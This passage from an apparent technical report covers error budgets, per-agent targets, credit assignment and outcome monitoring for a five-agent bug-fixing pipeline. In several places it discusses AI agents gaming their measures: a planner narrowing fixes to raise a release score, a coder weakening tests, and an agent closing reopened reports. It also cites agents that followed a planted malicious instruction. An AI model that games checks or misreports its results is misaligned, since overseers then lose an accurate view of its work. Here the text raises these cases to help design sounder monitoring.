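If every part stays within its share, at most 50 reports can fail. This holds whether or not the failures are independent, because two failures on the same report only lower the number of failed reports. *Analytically-Driven Resource Management for Cloud-Native Microservices* (2024) proves a similar result for response times. The sum of the five agents' 99th percentiles is an upper limit on the pipeline's 95th percentile, because each agent exceeds its own 99th percentile on at most 1% of reports, which makes at most 5% in total. Adding their 95th percentiles instead can give a misleading figure for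 the pipeline. The times have to include any waiting between agents.

The model provider has only one row even though all five agents use it. If the company set aside five failures for the provider within every agent's share, it would reserve 25 failures for a provider that may spoil only five reports. The company has to measure the provider's failures per report, not per call. If the provider fails on 0.1% of calls at random and each report needs 100 calls, 9.5% of reports will have at least one failed call. Retrying each failed call once would reduce this to about one report in 10,000, though it wouldn't help during an outage.

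The agents may not be able to reach 99.5%. Agents that now succeed 98% of the time would have to cut their failures by three quarters, from 20 per 1,000 to five. If they can't, and the company still needs its reserve of 25, it can safely promise only 87.5%. If it enforced 95% anyway, it would exceed its budget every month and never leave the freeze. Google suggests an aspirational objective, which a team tracks alongside the current one without triggering the policy. The company could enforce 87% for now and report its progress towards 95%.

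### Equal shares or shares by cost

Equal shares are simple, but some agents are cheaper to improve than others. In the table below, every agent starts with 20 failures per 1,000 reports, and halving a given agent's failures always costs the same amount.

| Agent | Cost of each halving | Failures allowed, equal shares | Total cost | Failures allowed, shares by cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
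| Planner | $20,000 | 5 | $40,000 | 5 | $40,000 |
| Coder | $40,000 | 5 | $80,000 | 10 | $40,000 |
| Tester | $10,000 | 5 | $20,000 | 2.5 | $30,000 |
| Reviewer | $20,000 | 5 | $40,000 | 5 | $40,000 |
| Deployer | $10,000 | 5 | $20,000 | 2.5 | $30,000 |
| **All five** | | **25** | **$200,000** | **25** | **$180,000** |

With equal shares, going from five failures to four costs about $12,900 for the coder and $3,200 for the tester. The company saves money by allowing the coder more failures and the tester fewer, until removing one more failure would cost about the same for every agent. Under this cost assumption, the cheapest division gives each agent a share proportional to the cost of halving its failures.

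This saves only 10%, though, and a company rarely knows these costs well. Equal shares are a reasonable starting point unless one agent is much harder to improve than the rest.

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, derive a similar rule for dividing tokens among agents that work in sequence. In their model, an agent's reliability rises with the length of its response, with diminishing returns. The best division gives every agent the same relative gain in reliability from one more token. Their example has five agents sharing 12,000 output tokens. If only response length limits reliability, their formula gives an end-to-end success rate of 74%, compared with 61% for equal shares. The agent that improves most slowly gets about 4,200 tokens and still fails 12% of the time, while the one that improves most quickly gets about 1,300 and fails 2% of the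 time. Both examples suggest that setting the same target for every agent is usually wasteful.

However, Yang and Zhu assumed the curves that relate tokens to reliability rather than measuring them on real agents, and longer responses don't always improve an agent's work. They also assumed that agents fail independently.

Any division also goes out of date. *MSARS* (2024) notes that an existing method's division of a response-time objective among small services may no longer suit any part of the chain once the pattern of calls between them changes. A company that replaces the coder's model or adds an agent should therefore recalculate the shares.

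### How many tasks it takes to show 99.5%

If an agent fails 0.5% of the time, the chance that it completes n tasks in a row is 0.995^n, which falls to 5% at 598 tasks. An agent therefore has to complete about 600 tasks without failing before the company can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.5%. If it fails once, the company needs about 950 tasks, and if it fails twice, about 1,260. The tasks also have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to judge each result correctly.

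Agents that meet their target often fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3%, well within its target, has only a one-in-six chance of completing 600 tasks without a failure. A company that runs this test on every new version would reject most versions of that quality, so it should plan for larger tests or accept less certainty.

An agent can exceed its monthly failure budget by chance. One with a true failure rate of 0.3% will exceed a budget of five failures in about 8% of months. With five such agents, at least one exceeds its budget in about 35% of months, and any automatic penalty would usually fall on an agent that had not got worse. An agent whose failure rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1% still has a 7% chance of staying within its budget in a given month.

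The end-to-end figure is less noisy because it includes more failures. If the pipeline's true failure rate is 4%, it exceeds its budget of 50 failures in only about 5% of months. The company could measure single agents over a longer period. Over three months, with a budget of 15 failures, an agent with a 0.3% failure rate exceeds its budget about 2% of the time, and an agent with a 1% rate almost never stays within it.

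### Failures that the budget doesn't count

The budget includes only failures that somebody notices. If the company's checks detect 60% of an agent's failures, five recorded failures mean about eight real ones. Under Thurgood's policy, if engineers discover that they misclassified errors that would have put the service over budget, they must work on reliability as if those errors had counted from the start. The bug-fixing company could similarly count a silent failure against the budget when someone discovers it, even if the customer doesn't see the wrong invoice until the next month.

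An audit can estimate how many failures have gone unreported. Suppose the company records 50 failures in a month, exactly its budget, then checks 200 of the 950 recorded successes with the customers and finds that four are false. At that rate, about 19 of the 950 are false and the real total is 69. The sample is small, so the number of hidden failures could be anywhere from about five to 48, but the company has almost certainly exceeded its budget.

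A strict target can also increase the share of failures that the company never sees, because it favours agents that guess over agents that ask for help.

### Harm that nobody can undo

An error budget treats all failures as equal. *Embracing Risk* compares two faults in an app for managing contacts: profile pictures sometimes fail to appear, or one user's private contacts are shown to another. Both faults could cause the same number of failed requests, but Google would shut the whole service down to stop the second. If the company's deployer deletes a customer's data, the budget counts that as just one of the 50 failed reports it allows. The company should instead handle such actions outside the error budget, with approval required beforehand and no failures allowed.

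Separate limits for each agent don't always keep their combined losses within the shared budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000. Their company could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the company's losses exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount.

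The proposed remedy is a shared account. Before an order goes through, a program outside the agents' control estimates how much the company could still lose after cancelling it and recovering what it can. The program keeps a running total of these amounts and refuses any order that would push the total over the limit. With it, no run exceeded the limit. A circuit breaker that stopped the agents after losses had reached the limit did much worse, because the orders had already gone through. When the circuit breaker's information arrived late, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

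The program provided this protection but let through only 14% of the orders in the rush. The protection also depended on accurate estimates. When the estimates were half what they should have been, 32% of runs exceeded the limit.

### The risk of exceeding an objective

A part that does much better than its objective can also cause trouble. Google runs a service called Chubby, which other programs use to coordinate their work. Chubby failed so rarely that teams built services which couldn't work without it, and those services broke when it did fail. If real failures haven't used up the downtime Chubby's objective allows in a quarter, Google's engineers now take it down on purpose, which exposes services that depend on it too heavily.

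The same could happen in the pipeline. If the coder reaches 99.9% for a year, engineers may decide that the reviewer can skip most of its checks. If a new model then brings the coder back to 99.5%, the coder still meets its target, but its failures have risen from one to five per 1,000 and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

To prevent this, the company could put faulty changes into a test copy of the pipeline and check whether the reviewer still rejects them, rather than break customers' reports on purpose. Google also treats an objective as both a minimum and a maximum, so that teams use spare budget to release features faster. The bug-fixing company could use its spare budget to try a cheaper model on some reports, as long as it has audited the successes first.

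### Dividing responsibility at GitLab

GitLab, which sells a software development platform, divides responsibility for failures among its teams. Its *Engineering Error Budgets* sets nearly every team an objective of 99.95%, which allows about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days, regardless of the team's size or how many features it owns. Each page or background job belongs to a feature category, and its failures count against the team that owns the category. A team that exceeds its 20 minutes of failure has to put reliability ahead of new features. After three consecutive months over budget, GitLab may restrict the team's feature work further.

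The equal targets work for GitLab because a request usually goes to only one team's feature. The platform's success rate is therefore an average of the teams' rates, weighted by traffic, and if every team reaches 99.95%, so does the platform. In the bug-fixing pipeline, every report passes through all five agents, so their failures add up. Five agents that each reach 95% could together fail a quarter of the reports.

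GitLab doesn't automatically exclude shared faults, such as a database outage, from the teams' budgets, but it can adjust the figures by hand if the effect is large. When more than five teams exceed their budgets in a month, one group investigates before GitLab issues the report, so that the teams don't each look for the same cause. Teams can get temporary exceptions with a review date, and one team has an objective of 99.79% while it does long-term work. The policy shows that a company can run such a system, but GitLab doesn't report whether the system made its platform more reliable.

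### Binding targets, diagnostic targets or none

A per-agent target is binding if missing it has consequences, such as a freeze or a penalty for the supplier. It is diagnostic if engineers use it only to decide where to look for a fault.

Binding targets make the most sense when different organisations own the agents. If the company buys its reviewer from a supplier, it can't control the supplier's releases, and a contract may be its only way to demand a given quality. *AgentSLA* (2025) proposes a formal language for writing such agreements about individual agents. Binding shares also guarantee that the system meets its objective if every part keeps to its share.

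Per-agent targets can work well if something keeps correcting them. *Autothrottle* (2022) describes a system that gives each small service in an application its own performance target. A learning program monitors the application's workload and chooses the targets that need the least processor capacity while keeping end-to-end response times within the objective. Those targets concern processor use, which a machine can measure exactly, whereas a planning agent's success is much harder to measure, and people or agents can game the measure.

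The case for diagnostic targets rests on those weaknesses and on the false alarms that small numbers produce. An agent may also exceed its share of the budget without doing harm. If the planner fails on eight reports and the coder on two, together they have used exactly the ten failures the company allows. Freezing the planner would then delay work without protecting any customers. Google recommends having as few objectives as possible and dropping any that a team never uses to settle an argument about priorities. By that standard, a diagnostic target is really a measurement with a threshold for investigation, not an objective.

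A small company could do without per-agent targets. If the same three engineers maintain all five agents, they don't need targets to establish who is responsible. Judging every agent's work on 1,000 reports a month would take up to 5,000 judgements, and the company might learn more by checking finished fixes.

But a single overall figure can hide a serious problem. *Agar* (2026), a study of software that adjusts computing capacity, set a limit of 300 milliseconds for the 95th percentile of response times. One existing system met this limit for all requests combined, but the 95th percentile was about 1.1 seconds for a type of request that made up less than 0.6% of traffic. The bug-fixing company could similarly collect separate figures for payments bugs and other important kinds of report, without measuring any agent.

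No study has compared the three approaches on the same group of agents, so the choice is a matter of judgement. The arithmetic supports making the end-to-end objective binding and using 99.5% as a diagnostic threshold for each agent. A per-agent target should be binding only if the agent has a separate owner, someone other than the owner can check its results, and it handles enough tasks that a real decline can be distinguished from bad luck.

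### Published proposals for agents

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a budget for agents' decisions. As a company uses up the budget, it gives the agents less freedom and sends more decisions to people. This suits agents better than a freeze on changes, because it reduces the harm even when no recent change caused the failures. But the budget counts policy breaches and invented actions together with ordinary failures, so fewer routine errors could offset a serious harm. The paper's three studies examine records of past failures, the features of 22 tools and the practices of 35 companies or other deployments. They don't test whether giving agents less freedom as the budget shrinks improves results.

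Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, now in public preview, gives each agent its own objectives and error budget, and can stop an agent with a circuit breaker when its budget runs out. Microsoft reports more than 1,257 passing tests, but these check that the software runs as intended, not whether companies using it have more reliable agents. One of its examples sets a target of 95% over 24 hours. An agent that handles 33 reports a day would exceed that budget with its second failure. Even if it succeeded on 98% of reports, it would exceed the budget on about 14% of days.

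| Proposal | What it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Telukunta and colleagues | Bad decisions across all agents | Surveys of failures, tools and deployments, but no test of the budget |
| Microsoft | Failures and costs of each agent | Tests of the software itself |
| Yang and Zhu | Tokens for each agent | Mathematical proof and an example with assumed values |
| Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | Losses that a group of agents can't undo | Simulation, and public records of agents' actions |

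Only Mohammadi and Bindschaedler test an assumption behind their budget with data on agent behaviour. They analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see whether agents in the same situation tend to take the same risky action. In one benchmark, the task largely determined which action an agent took. In the other, agents that met the same planted malicious instruction took the same outside action 84% of the time on average. These results support the assumption that agents' losses can come all at once, which is the main reason for a shared limit. They don't show how well the limit would work in a real company, where nobody knows the correct charge for each action in advance.

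## Scoring each agent by its effect on the whole task

An error budget limits how often each agent may fail, but it doesn't show whether raising an agent's score will lead to more finished tasks. In the medical system, for example, the gatherer's score did not correlate with correct diagnoses. A company can check for this problem before using a score to reward, train or select an agent.

### When a local score is safe to maximise

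A local score rates one agent's output. It is safe to maximise if it ranks the agent's possible outputs in the same order as the results they lead to. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, state this as an alignment condition. For any input x, and any two outputs y₁ and y₂ that the agent could produce from it,

if s(x, y₁) ≥ s(x, y₂), then E[R | x, y₁] ≥ E[R | x, y₂].

Here s is the local score, R is the result for the whole task, and E is the average over everything the later agents might do with the output.

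A score based on releases can break the condition, as with the planner that learned to repair only the invoices when the refunds were wrong too. Suppose its narrow plan leads to a release 97% of the time but never to a working fix, while a full plan leads to a release 90% of the time and to a working fix 88% of the time. The score would rank the narrow plan higher. Scoring plans by how many of the reported symptoms they cover would rank these two correctly.

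Whether a planner's score reflects its effect on the whole task depends on the agents that follow it. One coder may need the plan to name every file, while another may work better from a short description. A score that suits the planner today can therefore mislead engineers after they replace the coder.

Scoring every agent on the result of the whole task meets the condition automatically, but the agents learn slowly. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, explain that a shared result is a noisy signal because each agent's effect is mixed with the other agents' effects. In their experiment, 100 simple learning agents each decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, with the aim of making the devices' errors cancel out. Agents scored on the shared result had difficulty learning. Agents did best when each one's score was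 the shared result minus the average result that would have followed from the choices it could have made.

### The result with and without an agent

That score belongs to a family called difference rewards. The simplest version compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had taken a fixed default action:

difference reward = G(agent's action, others) − G(default action, others),

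where G is the result for the whole system. The agent's choice doesn't affect the part after the minus sign. If it switches to an action that raises G by three points, its difference reward also rises by three points, so the alignment condition holds whatever the default is. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a score with this property factored.

Suppose the bug-fixing pipeline succeeds on 91% of tasks with its reviewer and on 86% when a program approves every change automatically. The reviewer then adds five percentage points, or 50 more working fixes per 1,000 bug reports, whether it approves 80% of changes or 99%. A reviewer that approved everything would add nothing, even if it met its targets for speed and volume.

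An agent's score depends on the default it is compared with. The current reviewer, which brings the pipeline to 91%, scores one point against an older reviewer that brings it to 90%, and 91 points against a program that rejects every change. A new reviewer that brought the pipeline to 92% would score one point higher than the current one whichever default was used, so the choice doesn't affect how reviewers rank. It does matter if engineers use the score to justify the reviewer's cost, because they could inflate it by choosing a poor default.

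*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that calculating the reward requires either a known formula for the result or a simulator that can return to an earlier state. In a pipeline, the company has to run the later agents again, because they respond to what the reviewer did. If the reviewer rescues 7% of reports and spoils 2%, running about 280 reports with and without the reviewer gives an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference. If the company used separate groups of reports instead, it would need about 640 in each.

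*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies a similar comparison to an agent's decision to ask for information. The method replays the task with and without the query and deducts a penalty for the query. This could help the company judge whether the coder sends too many plans back to the planner.

A difference reward makes a poor fixed target because it also depends on how well the other agents perform. Suppose a better coder raises the success rate to 94% with automatic approval and 96% with the reviewer. The reviewer's contribution then falls from five points to two, even though its work is no worse.

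### Contributions that don't add up

Suppose the 91% pipeline would succeed on 86% of tasks without the reviewer, 87% without the tester and 70% without either. Removing the reviewer alone would lower the success rate by only five points, and removing the tester alone by four, because the other would still catch many of the faults that the removed agent would have caught. A company that added these figures would expect to lose nine points by removing both, but it would lose 21.

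The sum can also be too high. If the pipeline can't fix anything without a planner or without a coder, each of them is worth all 91 points. In a smaller example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), three agents' difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15, while the team's total is 14.

The agents' Shapley values, a measure from game theory, always add up to the team's total gain. Each value is the agent's average contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. The reviewer raises the success rate by 17 points, from 70% to 87%, if it joins before the tester, and by five points if it joins after. Its Shapley value is therefore 11 points. The tester's is ten, so the two add up to the total gain of 21. For five agents, the full calculation requires results for 32 combinations, compared with six for the difference rewards. The extra work doesn't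 help a company decide whether to remove the reviewer, because removing it would lower the success rate by five points, not 11.

Sometimes separate scores can't describe what the agents achieve together. *COSAC* (2026) tested a game in which the reward depended on how two agents' choices combined. A model with one term per agent explained 18% of the variation in reward on new cases, and adding terms for pairs of choices raised this to 64%. The coder's settings switch is similar, because it is harmless if the deployer turns it on, but the fix fails if the deployer doesn't.

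### Learning a local score from whole-task results

Optimas, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, learns a local score for each component of a system. Applied to the planner, it would work like this:

1. Run the pipeline up to the planner, and have the planner write two plans for the same bug report.
2. Run the later agents on each plan and see which one leads to the better result.
3. Train a scoring model to give the better plan the higher score.
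4. Adjust the planner to earn higher scores, for example by trying several versions of its instructions.
5. Run the whole pipeline on other reports, and keep the adjustment only if the overall result improves.
6. After keeping an adjustment, collect a few new pairs and update the scores.

Optimas trains the scores for all the components before it adjusts any component, then repeats steps 4 to 6 with a component chosen at random. It can also retrain a component's model or change numerical settings. Step 4 saves work because engineers can compare many versions of the planner without running the other four agents.

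In step 3, the scoring model minimises −log σ(s₊ − s₋), where s₊ and s₋ are its scores for the better and worse outputs, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as s₊ − s₋ grows. Wu and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the score that minimises this loss meets the alignment condition.

Optimas was tested on five systems with three to five components each, using models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The methods it was compared with include TextGrad, DSPy and hierarchical behaviour cloning (HBC). TextGrad uses a language model to criticise the final output and turn the criticism into suggestions for each component. DSPy searches for better instructions, and HBC trains components to imitate outputs from successful runs. The table gives each system's score out of 100 on its own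 measure.

| Task | Before | Best other method | Optimas | Methods that made the system worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending products | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | TextGrad, DSPy |
| Answering medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | TextGrad |
| Searching biomedical records | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | HBC |
| Answering questions from several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | HBC, TextGrad |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | HBC, TextGrad, DSPy |

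Wu and colleagues report that Optimas improves on the best baseline by a relative average of 11.92%. However, they leave out a slightly better competitor for product recommendation, and for code they compare Optimas with a method that did worse than leaving the system alone. Using the best alternative for every task lowers the average to 10.6%. They also turned off DSPy's ability to add worked examples to its prompts, which somewhat favoured Optimas.

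The gains in search and document questions are the most convincing. The product test had only 99 customers, so the improvement from 21.2 to 24.2 means three more correct recommendations, and the code test had only 70 tasks. But Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems, while each of the three methods described above made at least two worse.

The learned scores met the alignment condition only approximately. They ranked pairs of outputs in the right order 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% for medical questions to 91% for code. When GPT-4o judged the same components' outputs after seeing 20 examples, it was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Companies that have a language model rate each agent's step may therefore get unreliable ratings, although a current model might do better.

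### Replaying a single message

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent or message contributed to a shared result. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes C3, a method that assigns credit by replaying tasks. C3 returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes another message from the same agent, and runs the rest of the task several times. A message's credit is its average result minus the average for the alternatives.

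In a team of two small models that solved math problems, C3 replayed each message four times. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 separate replays. Two sets of 16 replays had a correlation of only 0.73, so there was little room for improvement. A model trained on the same data to predict the results reached 0.29. This suggests that learned scores like those in Optimas can be much less accurate than running the later agents, though Optimas used different tasks and scoring models.

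Chen and colleagues also used these credits to train the team. With each message limited to 512 tokens, the trained team scored 82.8% on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 74.5% when both agents received the same reward during training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5%, and training with C3 raised this only to 89.5%. Much of the larger gain at 512 tokens may therefore have come from learning to write shorter solutions.

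Longer teams were harder to score. The researchers replayed each of the first agent's alternative messages four times, split the replays in half and compared the rankings from each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. It fell mainly because the alternatives differed less in value, though chance variation also roughly doubled between two and ten agents. The first agent in the longest chain only restated the problem, and it made little difference which restatement the others read. Using their formula, the researchers estimated that matching the two-agent result would take roughly 200 replays of each message instead of four.

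An exact replay needs a record of everything the later agents read, including tool results, stored memories and the orchestrator's decisions. Even with that record, the replay fails if an agent has changed something outside it. The bug-fixing company would have to replay its deployer in a test copy of the program, because the real one would already contain the first release. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) adds that scoring messages this way takes more computation as the trace gets longer and the number of messages grows.

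Removing an agent altogether uses fewer resources but can give a misleading figure. Chen and colleagues show that a blank message may put the later agents in a situation they would never otherwise encounter, and that more replays don't correct the resulting bias. Replacing the reviewer's output with automatic approval is better than replacing it with silence, because the deployer normally receives approvals.

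In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in which one reasons about a problem and the other answers it. They scored the reasoning agent by subtracting the answering agent's result alone from the pair's result. After training, removing the reasoning agent lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 61.0% to 56.4% for one model, from 53.4% to 52.0% for another and from 77.6% to 76.0% for a third. The smallest drop amounts to only seven problems.

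This credit raised accuracy on MATH500 by one to two points for four models, compared with a shared reward. On a smaller test, three of the models gained at least ten points, but the fourth fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. With a different training algorithm, one model did worse on MATH500. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once, and their method used more computation than the shared reward, so the evidence for it is still weak.

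*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a shared reward, credit for each agent based on how removing it changes the result, and a reward for valid tool calls. On four sets of research questions, the trained system scored 14.05% higher than other multi-agent systems on average. The gain over the strongest of them was smaller, from 30.8 to 32.6 points. The share of subagents that harmed the result fell only from 5.48% to 4.40%.

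### Limits of scores based on the whole task

Scores based on the whole task still require whole runs. Optimas used the equivalent of 313 runs to tune the product recommender and an average of about 710 across the five systems. The recommender's training pairs used one run for each output. If the bug-fixing company used one run each to compare two plans that lead to a working fix 91% and 86% of the time, about 80% of the comparisons would be ties. The better plan would score higher in only 62% of the rest, so the company would need many pairs or several runs of each plan.

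The check on the whole system can also miss a harmful adjustment if it uses few inputs. Wu and colleagues used 20. If an adjustment lowered the pipeline's true success rate from 91% to 86%, the new version would still score higher than the old one on 20 reports about 22% of the time, assuming the two versions' results are independent.

The scores go out of date as well. After engineers improve the coder, the same plan may lead to a different result, which would make the planner's score inaccurate. The tester's score may also be unreliable, because it wasn't trained on tests for the kind of change the coder now makes. Optimas updates its scores with small batches of new pairs, which took 100 of the 313 runs for the product recommender. A company that relies on a supplier's model would need to update its scores whenever the supplier changes the model.

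Even perfect local scores don't guarantee the best system. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component would improve the result. Changing several components together might still improve it. Suppose a pipeline succeeds on 91% of tasks when the coder doesn't use settings switches and the deployer ignores them, but would succeed on 95% if the coder used switches and the deployer turned them on. Changing only the coder lowers the rate to 40%, and changing only the deployer lowers it to 90% because it wastes time looking for switches. A method that adjusts one agent at a time would reject both changes and stay at 91%.

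Engineers can test such pairs of changes, starting with agents where one passes work to the other. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) found in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* that model choice and model settings jointly determine performance. A useful pair may therefore also combine a new model for one agent with new settings for another.

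If the measure of the whole task is wrong, the local scores will be wrong in the same way. Optimas judged its document-question system by how closely the wording of each answer matched a reference answer. The learned score came to favour short answers, and the improved instructions limited answer length. Short answers do well on this measure but don't serve a user who needs an explanation.

Other ways of tuning whole systems have the same weakness. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 methods and traces the signals they learn from back to a measure of the system's performance. If the bug-fixing company counts every release that passes its tests as a success, a coder that weakens the tests will get a high difference reward, and Optimas will learn to score that coder's changes higher.

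## Monitoring outcomes and tracing failures

Any score based on the whole task requires a record of which tasks turned out well, so monitoring has to start with the user's result and then examine the agents. Hollan (2026), in *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026*, writes that customers judge agents by whether the work gets done, such as whether a case is resolved or a report is delivered. For the bug-fixing company, the work is done when the bug is fixed and does not return.

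### A fix that still works after 14 days

The company could count a report as a success if, 14 days after the release, the steps that first triggered the bug no longer trigger it, the customer hasn't reopened the report, and nobody has reversed the change or traced a new bug to it. A program can rerun the steps, and the company's records show whether the other conditions are met. The five agents must not be able to edit those records, or one of them could raise the measured success rate by closing a reopened report.

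Each report should count in the month it arrived, and as a failure if it has no release by its deadline.

The main drawback is delay. If fixes are due within three days and are checked again 14 days later, the company can't complete its figure for March until April 17. It can estimate the figure sooner from a quicker check, such as rerunning the steps on the day of release. Suppose 97% of the fixes that passed this quicker check in past months still worked after 14 days. If 970 of March's 1,000 reports pass it, about 941 fixes will probably still work after 14 days. That is below the 950 the company needs, so engineers can start looking for the cause straight away.

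Fourteen days is a compromise because some failures, such as the wrong tax on the next invoice, take longer to appear. Past records show how long customers usually take to reopen a report. If many take more than 14 days, the company has to wait longer or add a check that doesn't depend on the customer, such as producing a test invoice.

Google suggests two such checks for data pipelines. Engineers can feed in data whose correct output they already know, or they can recalculate a sample of outputs by a separate method that is too resource-intensive to use every time. The bug-fixing company could plant known bugs in a test copy of its product, or have an engineer try to reproduce a sample of fixed bugs by hand. Google adds that the test data has to resemble real data. That is hard with planted bugs, because whoever writes the bug report already knows what is wrong.

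### What request counts miss

Even when a company defines success well, the way it adds up successes can misrepresent what users experience. Many services report the share of requests that succeed. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) compares this share with its own measure in Google's office applications, such as Gmail and Google Drive. In one case, 1% of active users made 62% of the requests, so the share of successful requests mostly reflected how well the service worked for that 1%.

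When a service fails, some users give up, which makes the outage look smaller, and some programs keep resending the same request, which makes it look bigger. For example, one Gmail customer with more than 100,000 users had a much lower success rate than other customers because an outside program kept retrying a task that failed on very large mailboxes. The fault affected only a handful of users, and they could still read their email.

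The measure that Hauer and colleagues propose, user-uptime, counts minutes instead of requests. After a successful request, the service counts as up for that user until the next request. After a failed request, it counts as down until the next one. If the user makes no request for a long time (more than 30 minutes in Gmail), the whole gap counts as inactive and drops out. Then

user-uptime = all users' minutes up / (all users' minutes up + all users' minutes down).

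Suppose a user's requests succeed at 9:00, fail at 9:10, 9:12 and 9:14, and succeed at 9:20, 9:30 and 9:40. The service was up for 30 of the 40 minutes, or 75%, but only four of the seven requests succeeded, or 57%. If the user had waited until 9:20 after the first failure, the success rate would have been 80% and the uptime still 75%. Mukherji (2021), an engineer at Pinterest, gives a more extreme example where two of a user's three requests succeed although the service is up for only a quarter of the user's time.

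The formula gives more weight to users who are active for longer, so someone active for eight hours counts for more than someone active for ten minutes. Sending more requests in the same time no longer adds weight. Hauer and colleagues' statement that the measure weights all users equally is therefore not quite accurate.

A monthly figure also can't distinguish one long outage from many short ones. Hauer and colleagues therefore find the worst minute, hour, day and so on of the month, and plot the results. In one month, Google Drive and the messaging service Hangouts had the same overall figure. Most of Hangouts' failures came from one four-hour episode, while Drive had short failures throughout the month, which would continue until engineers fixed their cause. Google rescaled the published figures to keep the real ones secret, so the paper shows how the measures differ but not how reliable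 the services were.

Bug reports are too infrequent for user-uptime, but the same distortions can occur. Suppose one customer sends 400 of the month's 1,000 reports and gets working fixes for 99% of them. The other 49 customers send the remaining 600, and each gets working fixes for about 90%. The overall rate is 93.6%, but the average rate per customer is 90.2%. If a fix fails and the customer reports the bug again, the company should link the new report to the original.

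The company should also look at shorter periods. With 30 failures in a month, the pipeline has met its 95% objective, even if 20 of them occurred in the same three days and one report in five failed during that time.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Having people check 1,000 outcomes a month is expensive, so the company may use a language model to grade them instead. When failures are rare, even a fairly good grader can give a very misleading failure rate.

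Suppose 2% of tasks fail, and the grader catches 90% of the failures but also wrongly flags 5% of the successes. Of 1,000 tasks, 20 fail, and the grader flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 successes. In total it flags 67 tasks, or 6.7%, and 73% of the flags are false. A company that counted every flag as a failure would conclude that it had missed its 95% objective, although 98% of its tasks had succeeded.

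If the company knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work back to the true failure rate:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

Here that is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If the grader actually flags 4% of successes, the same 67 flags imply a failure rate of 3.1%, and if it flags 6%, they imply 0.8%. An error in the catch rate matters less, since a catch rate of 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only to 2.3%. The company can learn these rates only by having people check some tasks. To measure a false-flag rate of 5% to within one percentage point, it would need about 1,800 tasks that people had confirmed as successes.

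Even if the company knew both rates exactly, chance could easily throw off its estimate of 20 failures in a month by 16 in either direction. For a single agent that fails on 0.5% of 1,000 tasks, the formula would give a negative failure rate in about a quarter of months.

With so few tasks, people can get a better answer by checking the flags directly. They would review all 67 flagged tasks and find the 18 real failures. They would also check a random 200 of the 933 unflagged tasks for failures the grader missed. Only two of the 933 are failures, so they would probably find none. The company could then say with 95% confidence that the grader missed no more than about 12, which puts the month's failure rate between 1.8% and 3.0%. This takes 267 checks, compared with 1,000 to review every task.

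The company should mix the flagged and unflagged tasks and hide the grader's verdicts so that they don't influence the people checking. It also needs a new sample every month, because a new version of the coder may make mistakes that the grader is more likely to miss.

### Alerts when failures come too fast

If the deployer breaks on the third of the month, a monthly figure reveals the problem too late. A burn-rate alert warns engineers when failures are using up the error budget too quickly. The burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the failure rate the objective allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly until the end of the period, and at 2 it lasts half as long.

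Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends three thresholds as a starting point. The engineer on call gets a message immediately if a service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. Using 10% in three days only creates a ticket for the next working day. A service that uses 2% in one hour is using its budget 14.4 times too fast, because 2% of the 720 hours in 30 days is 14.4 hours.

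| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Failure rate, 99.9% objective | Failure rate, 95% objective | Bug reports in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 72% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | 30% | 8.3 |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 100 |

Google also checks a shorter period before it sends an urgent alert. For the one-hour threshold, the burn rate over the last five minutes must also exceed 14.4, so the alert stops soon after the problem ends.

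These thresholds suit services with strict objectives and heavy traffic. With a 95% objective, the fastest alert fires only if 72% of tasks fail. It could never fire with a 90% objective, because even a complete outage has a burn rate of 10.

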